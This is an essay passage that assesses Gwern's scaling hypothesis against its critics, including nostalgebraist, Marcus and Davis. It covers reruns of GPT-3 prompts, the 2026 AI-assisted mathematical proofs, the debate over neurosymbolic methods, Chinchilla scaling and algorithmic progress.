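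The best reply came from another pseudonymous writer, janus, who argued in the comments that many tasks take a long series of steps, and one fatal mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 100-step task about once in 38,000 tries. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Smooth progress on single steps can therefore turn a useless system into a useful one suddenly. The blogger welcomed the argument but pointed out that it works only if success rates are in the right range, and that the quality of ordinary writing, which also takes many steps, had improved smoothly.

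By the time the post appeared, nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it. Early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had shown some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The BERT comparison is also limited, because it shows that a small model can learn those particular tasks with retraining, while Gwern was most impressed that one model could do so many without any. Still, nostalgebraist was right that a falling loss doesn't guarantee better reasoning at any particular point, since a model can also lower its loss by learning more facts. Only tests of the larger models could show how much reasoning improved with each drop in loss.

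### The skeptics' failed predictions

The second half of *The Scaling Hypothesis* is about a different kind of critic. Gwern wrote that AI researchers have no coherent model of how progress happens and "do not learn from any falsified predictions". He described people who speak with a "voice of authority" and never give a number or say what would change their minds.

Gwern's main examples were eminent people who said in 2014, 2015 and 2016 that AI hype was excessive, that an "AI winter" of lost funding might follow and that brute force could not work. He thought the progress up to GPT-3 had refuted them, but he didn't name them or quote their forecasts. The links he collected for the essay don't seem to include their forecasts either, apart from a Hacker News thread near his remark about the experts of 2015. Readers can't tell whether these people predicted that larger networks would fail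 or only complained about exaggerated publicity, a complaint that GPT-3 doesn't refute.

The more specific cases are mostly in footnotes:

- **Dota 2.** Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI recalled people saying that existing reinforcement learning had no chance at this video game. OpenAI then succeeded with existing methods on a large scale. This is the clearest failed prediction in the essay, but it is secondhand and the people are anonymous.
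- **Jim Gray.** In 1999 Gray, a computer scientist, joked that supercomputers should be showing intelligence "any day now" and wrote that something fundamental was missing. He also said that their software was not on track to pass the Turing test within a decade, which was correct. Gwern's objection was that nobody had let neural networks use those machines for long enough to find out.
- **Neil Thompson and colleagues.** In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), they estimated how much computing future progress would need. Gwern criticized them for using scattered published results instead of controlled experiments. That is a criticism of their method, and no later result had yet proved them wrong.
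- **Gary Marcus.** Gwern accused Marcus of preparing excuses as models improved at Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle it. He quoted no prediction by Marcus. One of the links beside the remark is to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2022 paper that Marcus and Davis helped write, so Gwern must have added it later.

Gwern's point about computing power is better than his list. Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, recalled trying a neural network as a graduate student around 1981. He and his friends let it run overnight and for another day, then gave up. By Gwern's estimate, a 2020 graphics chip could do the same work in under a millisecond. An experiment that small couldn't show whether the method would work on a larger scale.

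Gwern's charge that critics don't go back to check their predictions is too broad. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and well-known skeptic of AI hype, published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, covering the years up to 2050, and checked them in *Predictions Scorecard 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020).

Picking out failures afterward is also an unfair test, because optimists have failed too. Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed many old AI forecasts and placed the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973, though it found that people often exaggerate how extreme the famous predictions were. Someone could use the failures from those years to mock the optimists, just as Gwern used the mid-2010s to mock the pessimists. A fair comparison would choose the forecasters first, then count everyone's hits and misses.

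Gwern could point to one impressive successful prediction, by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998 Moravec predicted that affordable computers would reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and rival humans in the 2020s. He based these dates on the falling price of computing, so the prediction was more than a lucky guess. But the price of a computer is much easier to check than whether a program is as intelligent as a mouse.

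The believers in scale had not predicted GPT-3's abilities either. Gwern said he knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively where they would appear, and the result surprised him too. He did make one testable guess, that models would solve benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd schemas, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. He also asked anyone still certain that general AI was decades away, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" The question was a reasonable one for Marcus and Davis, who discouraged researchers from using their tests to measure progress.

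## How have each side's claims aged?

In 2022, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gave a newer version of GPT-3 the six prompts that Marcus and Davis had published as failures. He counted four right answers and one wrong one, and gave half credit for a story about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. In the new continuation of a story about mixing cranberry and grape juice, the drinker took a sip to see whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste. The wrong answer was "He will like a bottom," which continued a story about buying a present for Jack, who already has a top.

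Alexander thought the same thing kept happening, with Marcus naming tasks that supposedly need real intelligence, a newer model doing them within a year or two, and Marcus finding harder ones. Alexander added that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, since a programmer could fix every complaint about a very simple chatbot without making it intelligent.

Davis and Marcus replied in June 2022 by running 80 of their prompts, nearly the whole set, on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that was by then publicly available. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The model went off topic less often and made fewer bizarre mistakes, but they called the rise in its success rate from 45% to 50% "only a slight improvement".

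They also objected that Alexander had rerun only failures, which can reveal improvement but never decline. If a model answers every question correctly half the time, and someone reruns six questions it got wrong, it will get about three right and seem to have improved when nothing has changed. In 2020, GPT-3 had already passed two of the four questions that Alexander counted as successes, the dining table and the cigarette, at the other setting.

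Some answers did get worse. When two of six frogs left a log and three joined, GPT-3 gave the correct total of seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. It also failed the Lobster Island story, one of its best successes in 2020. Its new answer was that the lost walker should continue north, although the bridge was now to the south.

However, the 45% baseline combines two settings, and Davis and Marcus used only one in 2022, with a temperature of 0.7. Separating the 2020 runs changes the picture:

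| Runs | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 59% | 6% | 35% |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 31% | 15% | 55% |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 50% | 10% | 40% |

At the same temperature, the success rate rose by 19 percentage points instead of five. The match isn't exact, because the 2020 runs also penalized repetition and excluded unlikely tokens, but "slight" understates the change.

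The prompts were chosen to make a model fail, and the grading was strict and not always consistent. Davis and Marcus marked as a failure an answer about a diner with no spoon that was, by their own account, fine except for a suggestion to ask for a fork. They passed an answer about mailing an eight-inch plate that sensibly began with finding a bigger box but then suggested cutting out a cardboard circle.

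### Did OpenAI patch the answers?

The economist Gary Smith concluded that GPT-3's answers had improved because contractors were rewriting the bad ones by hand. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to help train its newer models. In March 2022, Smith asked GPT-3 whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and it replied that there was no definitive answer. The next day, it chose the match.

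OpenAI denied employing anyone to edit answers, and Smith withdrew the claim. The contractors had written and ranked example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune the model generally. When someone else asked the campfire question several times in a row, GPT-3 sometimes chose the match and sometimes accepted either, so chance could explain the overnight change. Alexander had also tried similar questions alongside Marcus's GPT-2 prompts and found no sign of patching.

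The prompts had been online since 2020, so they may have been in later models' training text. OpenAI had also trained the newer GPT-3 on human examples, so its better scores can't show what size alone would have done, despite the title of Alexander's post, "AI Size Solves Flubs".

### Understanding, four years later

Marcus and Davis had written that GPT-3 learned only how words go with other words. Applied to its successors, this claim failed most obviously in mathematics. In January 2020, Marcus had reported that GPT-2 added one trophy to two and got five. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can "blow up". The problem was one of six remaining with a million-dollar prize. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language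 that lets a computer verify each step.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean code, likely more than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers.

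It is hard to see how a system could produce this proof by stitching together variations on text it had already seen, since no earlier proof existed and this one probably contains more Lean than humans had ever written. Aaronson (2026) made the same point with the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, which mocks a 2021 phrase for the view that language models only recombine words. Marcus and Davis may still have been right about GPT-3, since we can't infer what a much smaller model understood in 2020 from a proof its descendant produced in 2026.

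There is also good evidence on physical reasoning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a test in which an agent has to measure how an unknown material conducts heat. The agent gets a simulator and the result of one experiment, and it can run four more. The simulator may be wrong in ways the agent isn't told about, for example because the real sample has a glued joint. When the simulator left out real physics, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. This task is very different from getting a table through a doorway, and success at technical problems doesn't guarantee everyday common sense. But a system that can detect when a simulation doesn't match the world must be tracking more than which words go together.

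The warning about trust has aged better. In the same test, Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests practical computer tasks. Users still have to check the work. Mathematicians could accept 17 million lines from Claude because software checked them, but most questions people ask a chatbot can't be checked that way.

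Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus reasoned that artificial general intelligence wouldn't have needed the help. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks general intelligence has arrived, but it does little to support the older argument that these systems have no idea what they are talking about, because a collaborator with no grasp of mathematics would have been no use to Alpöge.

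### Do tools and code vindicate Marcus?

Marcus's strongest remaining claim is that scale alone would not be enough. In a later post, he explained that his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" had argued that scaling language models alone would not lead to general intelligence, and that developers would have to add symbolic tools, or programs that follow explicit rules. He said the essay had not set an upper limit on AI. Systems that combine such programs with neural networks are called neurosymbolic, and Marcus was already claiming vindication for them in July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*.

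Marcus's main example in 2026 was Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude. After its source code leaked, he pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line file containing if-then rules with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

The leak shows that Anthropic surrounded its model with a lot of ordinary code, but not how much of the improvement came from that code. One way to test this would be to run an old model and a new one inside the same software, then run the new one without it. If GPT-3 were hopeless inside Claude Code, the if-then rules could not be the main reason Claude succeeds there.

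In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites an experiment comparing purely neural robot controllers with a hybrid system that combines a neural network and a symbolic planner. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best neural controller 34%. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had practiced, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural controllers never finished. The hybrid also used far less energy. This is good evidence for using a planner on a puzzle with fixed rules, but robot controllers are a different case from a large language model that can write its own planner.

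Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes the opposite view. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Both men can cite Claude Code as evidence, because people wrote the rules around the model, but the model learned from data how to write programs and when to run them.

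The use of tools supports Marcus's claim that a bare text predictor would need help, but it is much weaker evidence that the predictor lacks understanding. Even when a calculator adds one trophy to two, the language model has to read the story and decide to add.

### What happened to Gwern's forecasts?

Gwern's central forecast was that getting better at predicting text would keep producing new abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, now describes the field in much the same way. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data.

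Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text that they had not trained on. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model at about 0.76, a total drop of 23%. The blogger nostalgebraist had doubted that falling loss would make models smarter quickly enough to matter. On this evidence it did, although the later models also had other kinds of training.

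Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so the size of the change might differ on other text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that gains from pretraining had not run out.

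They also help explain why Marcus sounded more convincing in 2025. In The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I.*, he wrote that scaling had worked for a while but was ceasing to work. He cited xAI's Grok 4, which had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but which he thought was only moderately better. OpenAI's loss was indeed falling slowly at the time, but within a year it was falling faster than at any point since GPT-3.5.

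Gwern did much worse at predicting what companies would do. In 2020 he thought an arms race was unlikely, and that Google and DeepMind lacked the conviction to bet on scaling. In a 2022 follow-up, he wrote that both were making scaling a priority. He then predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out that November, and Google later merged its two AI laboratories and put them to work on a competitor.

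In later notes on the follow-up, Gwern called this his "most important wrong prediction", but said he didn't feel bad about it because nobody can foresee such a moment. That judgment is lenient, but he had put the forecast in writing and marked it wrong, which he had accused the skeptics of never doing. His other grades are mixed. He had expected the largest image models to become robust against deliberately misleading pictures, and marked that unproven. He had also suggested that computer theorem proving was "perhaps" close to a sudden leap, which looks very good after the proofs of 2026.

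Gwern was too pessimistic about rhyme. He expected larger models to improve at it only slightly, because tokens hide the sounds of words. Later chatbots rhyme easily even though they still use tokens.

### How Chinchilla changed the recipe

Gwern had also pictured models with trillions of parameters, which followed from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, under which most of any extra computing should go toward a larger model. With ten times the computing, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times bigger but train it on only about 1.9 times as much text.

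In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that this was a mistake. After training hundreds of models of different sizes, they concluded that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, so a model trained with ten times the computing should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. The best ratio was roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. DeepMind tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter model with the same amount of training computation.

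Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Under the new rule, OpenAI could have used GPT-3's budget of 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, instead of 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

Gwern's forecast of trillions of parameters was a poor guide to how developers would scale, because many newer models activate only some of their parameters for each token. Their total parameter count therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much computing they use, though the amount of computing did keep growing. Gwern adjusted quickly, predicting in the 2022 follow-up that models that use every parameter on every token would peak in size with Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

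### How much of the progress came from scale?

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. This is striking because Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws that Gwern relied on. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X at about the same time that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

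That ceiling is about 320 times GPT-3's total, well within the 100 to 1,000 times that Gwern had foreseen. But OpenAI's 2020 formula predicts that, with the old methods, 320 times the computing would lower the loss by only 24%, about the same as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3 struggled to add five-digit numbers, while some of its successors do original mathematics. If one more step of that size can't explain this improvement, better methods and data must account for much of it.

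A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The figure includes reinforcement learning but covers only a single training run, so it leaves out earlier experiments and the computing a model uses to answer questions. Running 10,000 agents on one problem is also a kind of scaling, but not the kind shown in Gwern's loss curves. In March 2025, according to a note relayed by Willison (2025), Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 3.7 as below the 10²⁶ level too, but expected future models to be much bigger.

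Some of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of AI abilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning, though timing alone can't prove that either caused it.

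However, these methods cannot explain the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, because the loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins. The fall shows that the text predictors themselves were improving. Anthropic's figures are further evidence of this. 机器之心 describes an unreleased model from November with a much lower loss and clearly greater ability than Claude Fable 5.2.

A lower loss could come from more computing power or from using it better, and the two are hard to separate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, whose advantage over the older design grows as models get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds the same pattern in many other improvements.

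Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who adopts the design and goes from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ operations gains as much as if they had kept the old design and used 400,000 times the computing. Counting the increase in computing first attributes a factor of 100,000 to scale and 4 to the design, while counting the design first attributes about 364,000 to scale and only 1.1 to the design. Both calculations are correct, so there may be no single answer to how much of the progress should count toward Gwern's hypothesis. Davidson wants AI companies to publish measurements of their algorithms at different amounts of computing, which would at least show how large the overlap is.
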